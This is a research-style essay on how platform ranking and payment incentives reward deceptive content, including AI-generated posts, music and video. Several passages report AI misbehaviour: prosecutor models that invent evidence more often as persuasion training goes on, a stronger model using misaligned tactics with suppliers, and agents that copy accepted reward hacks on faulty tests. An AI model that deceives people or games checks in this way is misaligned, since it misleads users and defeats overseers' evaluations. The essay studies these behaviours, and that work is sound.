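In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect in a courtroom game. Small language models played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easier to identify than in a social media post. The prosecutor's reward was mainly the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds.

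Against a juror who began at 10%, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with changing the juror's mind, but so were some honest ones, including logical argument, and the prosecutors received the same reward whether they persuaded the juror honestly or deceptively.

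The models also became worse at recognizing invented claims as false, so at least some of their inventions were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The difference matters little to a reader.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Training them to recognize invented claims made them almost perfect at that task but hardly reduced their use of dishonest tactics. Subtracting points for each dishonest tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, though the models' persuasiveness then improved much less. Changing the reward worked better than instructions or knowledge, as the theory of creator incentives would predict. But the penalty relied on another model to check every game, while platforms check only some posts.

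Neither study trained a leading model to win engagement. Wei and colleagues mention a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. This suggests that greater ability doesn't prevent such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that engagement training would make it worse.

Training on real engagement data has given mixed results. *KARMA* (2026) describes models trained to earn Reddit karma, a post's score from user votes. In one version of the experiment, all six models became less accurate on a standard test of truthfulness, but in a version that used toxic material, three got worse and three improved. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that truthfulness also falls when researchers train a model on Reddit text without rewarding popularity. The drop in *KARMA* may therefore come from the text rather than the votes.

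### When another video costs almost nothing

AI can make deception more profitable even if the model is no more deceptive than a human writer. At $1 per thousand views, a video that costs $200 to make needs 200,000 views to break even. If AI cuts the cost to 20 cents, it needs only 200 views.

Someone could then publish a thousand videos for the price of one. If one video reached 500,000 views and the other 999 got none, the batch would still make a profit of $300. The creator doesn't need to know which false headline will work, because the ranking system will promote the one that does.

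*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports that Zou's own video team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video. With AI-written animation code, the team can make three to five a day if Zou checks each one, or twenty if nobody checks the content and the videos only have to look good. This is one team's experience, but it shows that checking now takes up much of the time needed to make a careful video, so a creator who skips it gains a bigger advantage than before.

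In the earlier model of a creator choosing between quality and deception, halving the cost of both makes the creator produce twice as much of each. The net effect on users also doubles, whether it was a benefit or a harm. If AI lowers the cost of deception but fact-checking stays slow, *k* falls as well, and the balance shifts towards harm. AI also makes a banned page easier to replace, since its owner can fill a new one with posts almost immediately.

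A large increase in new videos also makes it harder for platforms to find good ones. Zou and Xu describe a system that shows each new video to about a hundred people, then promotes the successful ones to larger groups. Users have limited time to watch these trial videos, so when uploads multiply, each video gets fewer viewers and luck has more influence on which ones are promoted.

In Zou and Xu's simulation, good videos start at 5% of uploads. If uploads triple, almost everything that reaches the largest group is still good. But if the extra videos are designed to do well in the trials, only about 7% of what reaches that group is good. Zou and Xu chose the numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to predict when a real platform would fail. But the results suggest that videos made to exploit the ranking system do more damage than the same number of ordinary bad ones.

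The effect on other creators' income depends on how the platform pays. TikTok used to divide a fixed fund according to views, so as more creators joined, they had to share the same money. Zou and Xu cite one well-known creator whose pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views. TikTok closed the fund in December 2023.

When a platform pays creators from a fixed pool, fake views take money from honest creators, but uploads that nobody watches don't. Suppose a platform divides $1 million among a billion views, and automated accounts add 100 million fake ones. An honest creator with the same audience as before then earns about 9% less.

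### Songs without listeners

People upload nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day to Deezer, a French music-streaming service, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). On peak days, that is more than half of all new music on the service. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported that the number was 10,000 a day in early 2025.

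These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming fraud means arranging fake plays, often with automated accounts, to collect royalties. The song may have no real listeners to mislead. The play count is false, so labelling the song or checking its lyrics wouldn't help.

Most fraudulent streams in 2025 were of music that wasn't AI-generated. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud at 8% of all streams that year. If AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they made up about a third of the fraudulent streams.

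Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects when it calculates royalties, so they don't reduce other musicians' pay. Since July 2026 it has also taken down AI tracks that people use for fraud or that have had no plays for six months. But it still pays for genuine plays of other AI tracks.

Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from recommendations and editorial playlists, and it says this is why they get so few plays. Their small share of streams therefore doesn't show that listeners dislike AI music. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. Listeners can mistake an AI song for human work, which is a form of deception if the song gains plays as a result.

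Deezer says its detector misses only about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks. But Deezer sells the technology, and its head of research has acknowledged that the detector recognizes only songs from certain tools and that people can get around it, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer may therefore be undercounting AI uploads.

### Paying for AI content, and labelling it

Most platforms' rules on AI content include little about money. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues examined 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Just over two-thirds had published rules or statements on AI content, mostly about labeling it and applying existing bans to it. Fewer addressed payment, mainly sites for creative work or sharing knowledge.

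Platforms have since taken different positions. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) reports that YouTube's chief executive made managing "AI slop", or low-effort AI content, a priority for 2026. A Facebook vice-president said the company treats such content the same as human work. Both companies also offer creators AI tools for making it.

Refusing to pay for any AI content would be a poor way to fight deception. Li and Banks describe an AI-generated video, with 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white cat. Few viewers will come away from it with a false belief. A person can also invent a story about contaminated water without using AI.

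Labels are a milder option. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Personas" label for AI-created artist profiles (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). X's rule goes further by tying payment to disclosure, but it covers only war videos.

Creators have a reason to hide their use of AI if labels put viewers off. Suppose a video would earn $100 without a label and $80 with one, but only $40 if the creator were caught hiding AI use. If the platform catches a quarter of undisclosed videos, hiding AI use earns $85 on average, $5 more than disclosing it. Disclosure earns more once the platform catches over a third of them.

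*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this choice, in which creators also decide whether to use AI. In its model, requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheaper to make. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI. If it is very good, the label puts viewers off content they would have valued. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict enforcement to partial checks and finally to no rule.

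"Best" here means most profitable for the platform. Creators as a group lose from disclosure, even when the platform gains. The model also assumes that better content attracts more engagement, so it leaves out the posts that worry critics most, those that attract engagement because they are false. A platform could reasonably require disclosure for realistic news footage even if dropping the rule would be more profitable.

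A label also shows how someone made a post, not whether it is true. It helps when the deception depends on how the post was made, as with a fake video of a missile strike, but not when an AI model writes a false caption for a genuine photograph.

### Agents that copy accepted cheating

Someone running many pages could give the work to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, and let them learn from one another's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads among such agents, using programming tasks instead of social media posts. Each task included one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade.

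In one set of experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. They could still see in the record a method that could pass the faulty test. Demonetization has a similar weakness if a post stays online with its view count, because others can see that the trick attracts attention even if it no longer earns money.

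Unlike creators, these agents had no audience, income or reputation. They could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas a creator can also win views honestly. The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But an operator who wants deceptive posts can choose a model that deceives more readily, and can copy successful posts without waiting for the agents to do it.

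## Can a ranking system be trained on long-term value?

Creators and AI agents copy whatever posts attract attention, which would do little harm if those posts were also good for people. A platform can't prevent the copying, but it can change which posts succeed. For example, it could rank posts partly by long-term value, meaning how much they benefit people over weeks or months, as well as by how likely people are to click or reply today. Several platforms now attempt this by asking a few users what they thought of a post and predicting how everyone else would have answered. This seems to help against posts that disappoint people, but much less against lies that people keep believing.

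### Four possible measures

Nobody can observe long-term value directly, so a platform has to choose a proxy. One option is retention, or whether people keep using the service, which companies track with figures such as daily active users. Another is satisfaction, which a platform can measure by surveying people about a post they have just seen. It could also ask them some days later whether they regret the time they spent on the post. A fourth option is considered judgement, or what people would want after reflection, ideally knowing the facts.

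These measures can disagree about the same post. The table shows how someone who believes the false story about the town's water might respond.

| Measure | What the platform finds out | When | Response of someone who believes the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether the user comes back | Days to years later | May come back more often, for updates |
| Satisfaction | Whether the post was worth seeing | Within seconds | Says yes |
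| Regret | Whether the user is still glad to have seen it | Days or weeks later | Says yes, unless the truth has come out |
| Considered judgement | Whether the user would want it, knowing the facts | After someone checks the facts | Says no |

Only the last measure matches how a well-informed person would judge value to the user, but it requires someone to establish the facts first. Platforms mostly use retention and quick surveys. Asking users afterwards can still reveal a lot. Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, has compared some engaging content to a "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

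Companies care most about retention. Executives would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention, according to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, published by the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety. Jonathan Stray argued in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

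Retention is a reasonable sign of long-term value, but it shows that people choose an app over the alternatives, which isn't the same as benefiting from it. People also return out of habit, because their friends are there, or because they are worried about their tap water. The people who felt slightly better after deactivating Facebook had been returning to it too.

### What keeps people coming back

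Engagement ranking raises retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a one-day meeting where 18 people from platforms, universities and the Integrity Institute compared what they knew. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to stay. In public experiments in 2020, a largely chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a similar long-running test saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

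In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Abandoning ranking would so be a poor remedy for deception. The experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds also used signals of quality.

A quality signal is a score that doesn't depend on who is looking at the post, such as the probability that the post is clickbait. Facebook removed many of these signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. The signals for clickbait and for pages that exist to show advertisements made the most difference.

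Clickbait deceives people by creating false expectations, and this result suggests that they eventually drift away from a feed that keeps disappointing them. A company could reach the wrong conclusion because tests before a launch usually last only one or two weeks. YouTube saw a milder reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months, and YouTube reports an eventual gain of 0.5%.

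A company can catch such reversals by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive its ranking changes for six months or more. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

Ranking posts for retention doesn't penalize everything that critics dislike. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, which drive users away, from nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks, which often keep them. Deceptive posts could have either effect. A headline that the article doesn't support annoys readers within a minute, while a false warning that they believe may bring them back every day.

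### Predicting an outcome before it arrives

A platform can't wait two years to decide which video to show next, so it uses surrogate measures, which predict a delayed outcome from early signals. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) gives the example of a bookseller that uses how much of an ebook a customer has read so far to predict whether they will finish it.

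A platform can also update its forecast as evidence comes in. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) combines early signals with the delayed results that have already arrived, so the system can learn without waiting several weeks or relying on early signals alone. In a test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method beat short-term surrogates.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses surrogates to decide which past behaviour its ranking model should learn from most. Separate models estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue, and training gives more weight to the kinds with the strongest associations. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new ranking system raised the company's main online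 measure, which it doesn't name, by 0.006%. The test replaced the whole ranking model, so it can't show how much the surrogates contributed. Netflix also chooses what goes into its catalogue, so it doesn't have to deal with anonymous creators posting hoaxes.

The main problem with surrogates is Goodhart's law, which means they may stop predicting the outcome once a platform tries to raise them. Suppose 90% of people who comment on videos are still using an app a month later, compared with 60% of those who don't comment. If 10% of users comment, overall retention is 63%. A ranking change that doubles the number of commenters would raise retention to 66% if the new commenters also stayed at the 90% rate. But the original commenters may have stayed because they were already loyal. If false headlines provoked the new ones into commenting, they may still stay at the old rate of 60%, and overall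 retention would remain 63%.

Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus among platforms on how to choose the ranking weights that maximize retention. Experiments can measure the effect of a change, but a company would need to run many large, long experiments. Past data are plentiful, but they mix the effect of a signal with differences between users.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, modelled two kinds of content. "Chocolate", which could include manipulative or provocative posts, attracts immediate engagement but gradually makes users less satisfied with the service. "Kale" is less tempting but gradually makes them more satisfied. A single recommendation hardly changes a user's overall satisfaction, so with enough noise in the data, the long-term value of the two kinds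 looks almost equal. The researchers propose comparing longer runs of each kind, which gives the difference time to build up.

### From a few answers to a score

Surveys give a faster signal than retention. A platform asks users about a small random sample of the items they viewed, trains a model to predict their answers, adds the prediction to the ranking score and tests the new ranking on users.

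YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time they spend on a video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered, and holds back some of the ratings to test the predictions.

Very few people answer such surveys. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after they had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the question appeared on about 0.5% of views and people answered it less than 2% of the time, which is at most one answer per 10,000 views. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing the answers during training, the researchers gave the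 survey data its own part of the model, then used that part to adjust the main ranking.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. They are too weak to show what one person will think of one post, but they could still improve the average post shown across billions of views.

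A simple version of the new ranking rule is:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted satisfaction

Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.10 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.2, while post B has 0.08 and 0.6:

Post A: 0.10 + 0.2w

Post B: 0.08 + 0.6w

If the platform ignores satisfaction, A ranks first. B overtakes A when w is above 0.05, because 0.4w is then greater than 0.02. With w at 0.1, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.14.

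Now suppose A is the misleading post about the town's water and B is the accurate one. Of the readers who see through A, 20% say they are satisfied with it, compared with 80% of those who believe it. The table shows how large w must be for B to rank first.

| Readers who believe A | Predicted satisfaction with A | Weight above which B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| One in three | 0.4 | 0.1 |
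| Half | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Two in three or more | 0.6 or more | No weight is enough |

A higher weight can counter a lie that convinces some readers, but it increases the lie's lead when more than two-thirds of them believe it.

YouTube acknowledges this problem, noting that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore also uses trained evaluators, who judge, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate or misleading. A model applies their judgements to the rest of the site and demotes "borderline" videos, which include conspiracy theories and other harmful misinformation. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels viewers didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. Arab News had reported concerns that ranking by satisfaction alone could trap people in bubbles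 of misinformation.

### Which question to ask

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Participants in the industry workshop said that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and that most people choose four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with options that go up to "absolutely outstanding". People also respond differently when a platform asks whether a post is good for the world instead of whether they like it. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can search for an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision it already wants to make.

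*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, tested whether people's survey answers helped predict if they would come back the next day. It compared three questions in 18 countries, with 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Without survey data, the predictions were right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. Adding answers about how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83.0%.

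Unsurprisingly, a question about returning predicts whether people return, but the next day is too soon to show long-term value. People may also expect to spend time on a platform again even if they don't think it was well spent. A platform that picks its survey questions by how well they predict retention will end up measuring retention rather than long-term value.

### What the recent tests found

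In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking raises retention, although several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with retention. Company researchers have since published several tests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one with more than 10 million users.

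| Survey question | Length of test | Retention | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the video (Kuaishou) | 7 days | +0.04% | Watch time up about 0.5% |
| Likely to return for similar posts (Meta researchers) | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03% | "Not interested" responses down 2.6% |
| Video matches interests (Facebook Reels) | Not disclosed | Increase, no figure given | Engagement up 5.2% |

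Ranking by survey answers didn't reduce engagement in these tests, which weakens an old business objection to it. But the retention gains are tiny, and the margin of error on the 0.03% gain is almost as large as the gain. The tests, which ran for one and two weeks, were also too short to show long-term value, since Facebook's holdout group was still giving a misleading result after a month.

None of the three tests measured deception. Bakhshi and colleagues found a 1.36% drop in content that users had reported, and Meta recorded a 0.34% fall in what it calls integrity violations on Reels, but people report posts and break rules for many reasons. An older Facebook experiment came closer by measuring views of misinformation. Adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut those views by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020, according to internal documents cited by Cunningham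 and colleagues, though most of those views remained. The drop may have occurred because some readers recognized the falsehoods, or because the misleading posts had other faults that people disliked.

### Agreement across divided groups

A platform can also consider who approves of a post. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 40% of each party like another. In a feed with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the first post has the higher average approval, 45% to 40%. If the platform ranks each post by its approval from whichever party likes it less, the second wins, 40% to 10%. This approach is called bridging-based ranking.

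An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used the same idea to choose which Community Notes to display, and its researchers found that the chosen notes were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

The evidence for ranking a feed by what both parties value is weaker. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 1,433 people had political posts in their feeds replaced with ones that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to value. Their hostility to the other party didn't fall significantly, and they spent less time on X. Across all five rankings tested, an index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two rankings had significant effects individually: one that added credible news, and one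 that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

Agreement across parties should help against lies that flatter one party, since the other will reject them. The water story might pass easily because it may alarm Democrats and Republicans equally. An accurate report of a scandal could do badly if one side doesn't want to hear it. Agreement is probably more informative for Community Notes, because raters there judge a correction rather than whether they enjoyed a post.

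### Keeping creators in business

Holdout groups, like other tests on users, don't show how creators respond to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect creators to make more constructive posts if platforms adopt rankings like theirs, but their experiment couldn't measure that.

In a 2020 model by Mladenov, Boutilier and colleagues, creators stop posting if they don't get enough engagement. Always showing each user the best available match can then leave users worse off, because small creators quit. The researchers instead look for the way of matching users with creators that gives users the most long-term value while keeping enough creators viable to sustain it.

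Suppose a small platform has 100 users and two creators, each of whom needs 20 viewers a week to continue. The popular creator's videos are worth 6 to each of 85 users and 2 to each of the other 15. The specialist's videos are worth 5 to each of the 85 and 10 to each of the 15.

| Policy | Total value in the first week | Total value in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Show everyone their favourite | 660 | 540 |
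| Send five of the popular creator's fans to the specialist | 655 | 655 |

Under the first policy, the specialist has only 15 viewers and quits, so the 15 fans have to watch something they hardly like. Under the second, five people each get slightly less than they could have had, and the platform can choose a different five every week.

This approach protects honest specialists only if the platform knows what their work is worth to people. If it measures value by engagement, it might keep a successful hoaxer in business. Also, creators in the model can only continue or quit, whereas a real creator who is short of viewers may turn to false headlines.

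In the model of Yao and colleagues, creators stay with one subject and decide only how often to post. More precise matching pleases users immediately but gives creators less reason to post, because extra posts draw few viewers away from other creators. Suppose there are two creators and two users, each user likes only one of the creators, and costs rise with the square of output. If users see the creator they like 88% of the time instead of 50%, each creator posts about 35% less.

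Yao and colleagues treat total output as a sign of a platform's long-term health. That made more sense when every post took some effort. AI-generated songs that nobody plays raise total output, and so do hoaxes.

### Could creators learn to game the surveys?

Random surveys are harder to manipulate than likes. A creator can buy likes or beg for comments but can't choose which viewers the platform will survey. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video with 100,000 views gets at most ten answers, so a creator would have no realistic way to find and bribe the respondents. But a creator can easily ask every viewer to press "satisfied" if a survey appears, and some probably would.

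The model that predicts the answers is easier to manipulate. On Reels, Meta feeds it the main ranking system's predictions of how users will behave, and Bakhshi and colleagues use similar inputs. If people have usually been satisfied with videos that draw many likes, a trick that raises predicted likes will also raise predicted satisfaction until enough real answers correct the prediction. A platform needs about 100 answers to estimate a satisfaction rate to within ten percentage points, which takes about a million views at one answer per 10,000 views. A trick used in thousands of videos will soon get that many views, but a single hoax may not get them before people have moved on.

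Creators could also switch to lies that please people. Viewers rate an empty headline poorly in surveys, but they may love a staged rescue of a stray dog or a false cure for arthritis. The switch could sometimes do more harm, since an empty headline wastes a minute while a false cure could lead someone to stop taking medicine. YouTube tells creators that satisfaction counts and advises them to make sure the opening delivers on the title's promise, but a video about a false cure could follow that advice too.

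Uncertainty about the scoring may slow efforts to exploit it. According to a YouTube director quoted in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, each signal's importance varies between people and over time, and watch time may matter more on a television and a like more on a phone. Changing weights are harder to exploit than fixed ones, though creators can still repeat whatever works.

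Noise slows down honest creators too. Suppose one creator's videos satisfy 70% of viewers and another's satisfy 50%. With ten answers each, the second creator will do at least as well as the first about a quarter of the time. A creator who spends a week checking facts may never see the effort rewarded. A platform could combine answers across all of a creator's videos, which would reduce the noise but favour established accounts over good newcomers.

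The delay is easier to justify where deception does the most damage. A platform can rank comedy mostly by engagement, since a disappointing joke does little harm, and rely more on surveys and human evaluators for health and politics. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the industry workshop reported ranking political and health posts differently.

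A platform could also ask people about the water story a week later, after telling them the result of the safety test. Their answers would come too late to stop that story from spreading, but they could lower the ranking of the account's next story.

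## Can payments be designed so that honest work earns more?

A platform can change how a creator's score turns into money without changing the score itself. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules under which honest work might earn more than deception, some of which work through exposure rather than cash. Whether a rule would favour honesty depends mostly on what the platform can measure.

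| Rule | What the platform must measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pay creators for what they add | How well each post suits each user | Proofs and simulations |
| Drop creators whose titles oversell | Value after the click | Proofs and simulations |
| Drop creators after one poor post | Quality of every post | Proofs |
| Charge entry fees and return them as prizes | Relative quality | Proofs and a simulation |
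| Require a minimum audience | Views or viewing time | In use on YouTube and elsewhere |
| Pay people who correct false posts | Whether a correction is right | In use on Weibo |
| Reward readers' trust | Presses of a button | Online experiments |
| Let audiences pay | Only the payments | In use on Patreon and YouTube |

### Paying for what a creator adds

Payout programmes generally pay more for posts that suit users better. In most, the platform's total payout to creators also never falls when one creator improves. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this second property monotonicity and shows that it can crowd creators into popular subjects.

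Suppose three creators each cover one subject for six users. Four users want football, one wants chess and one wants gardening. The platform pays $1 per user, split equally among the creators who cover what that user wants. If all three cover football, each earns $1.33. A creator who switched to chess or gardening would earn only $1, so nobody switches, and two users get nothing they want. In a large market of this kind where users look only at the top post, creators deliver about half of the possible welfare (users' benefit minus creators' costs).

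Yao and colleagues propose a rule that depends on how far each creator is ahead of the creators ranked below. Write *s* for how well a post suits the user, from 0 to 1, and *a* for the attention that users give to each position in the ranking. Then:

pay for rank i = aᵢ(sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁) + aᵢ₊₁(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ₊₂) + …

Suppose the top post gets 1 unit of attention, the next gets 0.25 and the third gets none. The table shows what happens when the creator in second place improves.

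| | Scores | Pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.10, 0 | 0.50 |
| After | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.15, 0 | 0.40 |

Under this rule, each creator earns exactly what the user would lose if that creator left. When a weaker creator improves, their pay rises, but the better post still earns more. Total pay falls because the top creator is now easier to replace.

In the football example, if users look only at the top post, two equally good creators who cover the same subject earn nothing from it. The three creators therefore cover different subjects and earn $4, $1 and $1, and every user finds something. Yao and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium under their rule achieves the highest possible welfare, though some markets may also have worse ones. The rule did better than common alternatives in their simulations.

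All this assumes that the platform knows how well each post suits each user. If it uses engagement scores instead, the rule can favour a misleading post. The accurate post about the town's water scored 0.15 and the misleading one 0.54. If users look only at the top post, the misleading creator earns 0.39, the difference between the two scores, and the accurate one earns nothing. The rule does discourage many pages from repeating the same rumour, but a creator who invents a new one has no competition. An honest creator can also lose all pay for a post if someone else publishes a perfect copy and the platform doesn't detect it.

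### Titles that promise too much

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study creators who can make people click by exaggerating. In their model, a creator chooses a click rate, *s*, by writing a title and picking a thumbnail. The content's value to someone who has clicked, *m*, is fixed. The platform wants clicks on good content but loses out when the click rate and the value are far apart:

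platform's benefit = sm − λ(s − m)²

The weight λ sets how much a mismatch between click rate and value matters. With λ = 5, the platform prefers a title appealing enough to bring the click rate to 1.1 times the content's value, but no higher. For content with a value of 0.75, that is a click rate of 0.825.

Creators want as many clicks as possible, so without a penalty they exaggerate until everyone who sees their content clicks on it. Always recommending the creator with the best content doesn't solve this, because that creator can then exaggerate safely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the platform knows the value of each creator's content in advance.

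The algorithm estimates a plausible range for each creator's click rate and value. It recommends the creator whose value might be highest and permanently drops anyone whose click rate clearly differs from the one the platform prefers. In every equilibrium, the creator with the best content stays close to that preferred rate. In simulations with four creators, that creator learned to stop exaggerating. Among the others, those with worse content exaggerated more, because the platform seldom recommended them and they had less to lose. Under a standard learning algorithm, all four kept their click rates near 100%.

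The algorithm needs a lot of evidence to drop a creator. With the simulation's settings, a creator with content worth 0.75 and a click rate of 1 would get about 3,100 recommendations before being dropped, even though the algorithm observes the content's value after every click. If the platform relied on surveys, with at most one answer per 10,000 views as at Kuaishou, it would need more than 8 million views. The algorithm also drops creators whose click rates are too low for their content, which would penalize a good teacher who writes dull titles.

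The method works against deception that creates a false expectation, because viewers discover the trick after clicking. It wouldn't catch the story about contaminated water. Readers who believe that story will rate it highly, so its measured value will match its click rate.

### Keeping up the effort

What creators earn today depends on what they posted before. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can discourage effort when the platform learns slowly. Standard learning algorithms give each new post less weight as evidence builds up, so one good post barely changes a creator's future recommendations and creators have little reason to work hard.

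Suppose creators value the next round's income at 90% of this round's, and the cost of effort is the effort squared. If the learning rate is one divided by the square root of the number of rounds, equilibrium effort is at most about 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000.

Hu and colleagues propose that platforms stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set quality even once. If ten creators share recommendations equally and each recommendation is worth 1, staying eligible brings each creator 0.1 in the next round, which is worth 0.09 today. Creators will therefore put in up to 0.09 worth of effort, enough to reach a quality of 0.3. Reaching 0.4 would take 0.16 worth of effort, so if the platform required it, some creators would do better to stop trying and accept removal. A more elaborate version gives creators separate standards and audiences so that they can specialize.

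The proof assumes that the platform sees the true quality of every post at the end of each round. If the platform instead misjudges 1% of good posts, a permanent penalty will have removed almost two-thirds of honest creators by their hundredth post. The penalty also does little to deter people who plan to abandon their page next week, and they are among the most likely to deceive.

### Fees and prizes

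A platform could also charge creators to take part. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) analyses fees that go back to creators as prizes. In one example, three creators compete for two prizes of 0.5, and the cost of making a post equals its quality. The quality of the best post averages 0.45. If the platform charges each creator 0.5 and pays prizes of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, that average rises to 0.6.

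Here the fee funds a bigger first prize. It keeps nobody out, since even the creator in last place gets it back. The best post gets better, but the average quality of all three posts stays at one-third, so the others get worse.

When creators share a fixed pool in proportion to quality, fees can drive some of them out. In a simulation of 30 creators with different costs, a moderate fee raised the quality of the best post but reduced total quality, and a high fee drove away too many creators. Without a fee, a creator's ability to enter such a market depends on how cheaply they can produce poor content. AI has reduced that cost, which makes proportional sharing look riskier than it did a few years ago.

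*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* finds that giving the entire reward in such a contest to the top creator maximizes the quality of what users see. With three creators and the same costs as before, users see an average quality of 0.6 if the platform always recommends the best post, compared with 0.4 if it recommends the top two equally often. But if each improvement costs more than the last, the average quality of everything creators make is highest when all but the last-placed creator get equal shares. A platform that cares about both goals should give nothing to the last-placed creator, equal shares to those in the middle, and at least as large a share to the winner.

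These results depend on ranking posts by quality. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real measures of quality are noisy, and suggest that quality could mean the chance that a user engages with a post. Under that definition, the false water story counts as the better post, and a bigger first prize makes it more profitable.

### YouTube's higher threshold

Creators must meet audience thresholds to join YouTube's monetization programme, and the viewing thresholds will double for new applicants on 1 February 2027. Applicants will still need 1,000 subscribers, along with either 8,000 hours of watch time in the past year, up from 4,000, or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days, up from 10 million, according to *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization* (Hutchinson, 2026). YouTube describes these as the first significant changes since 2018 to a programme with over 3 million creators.

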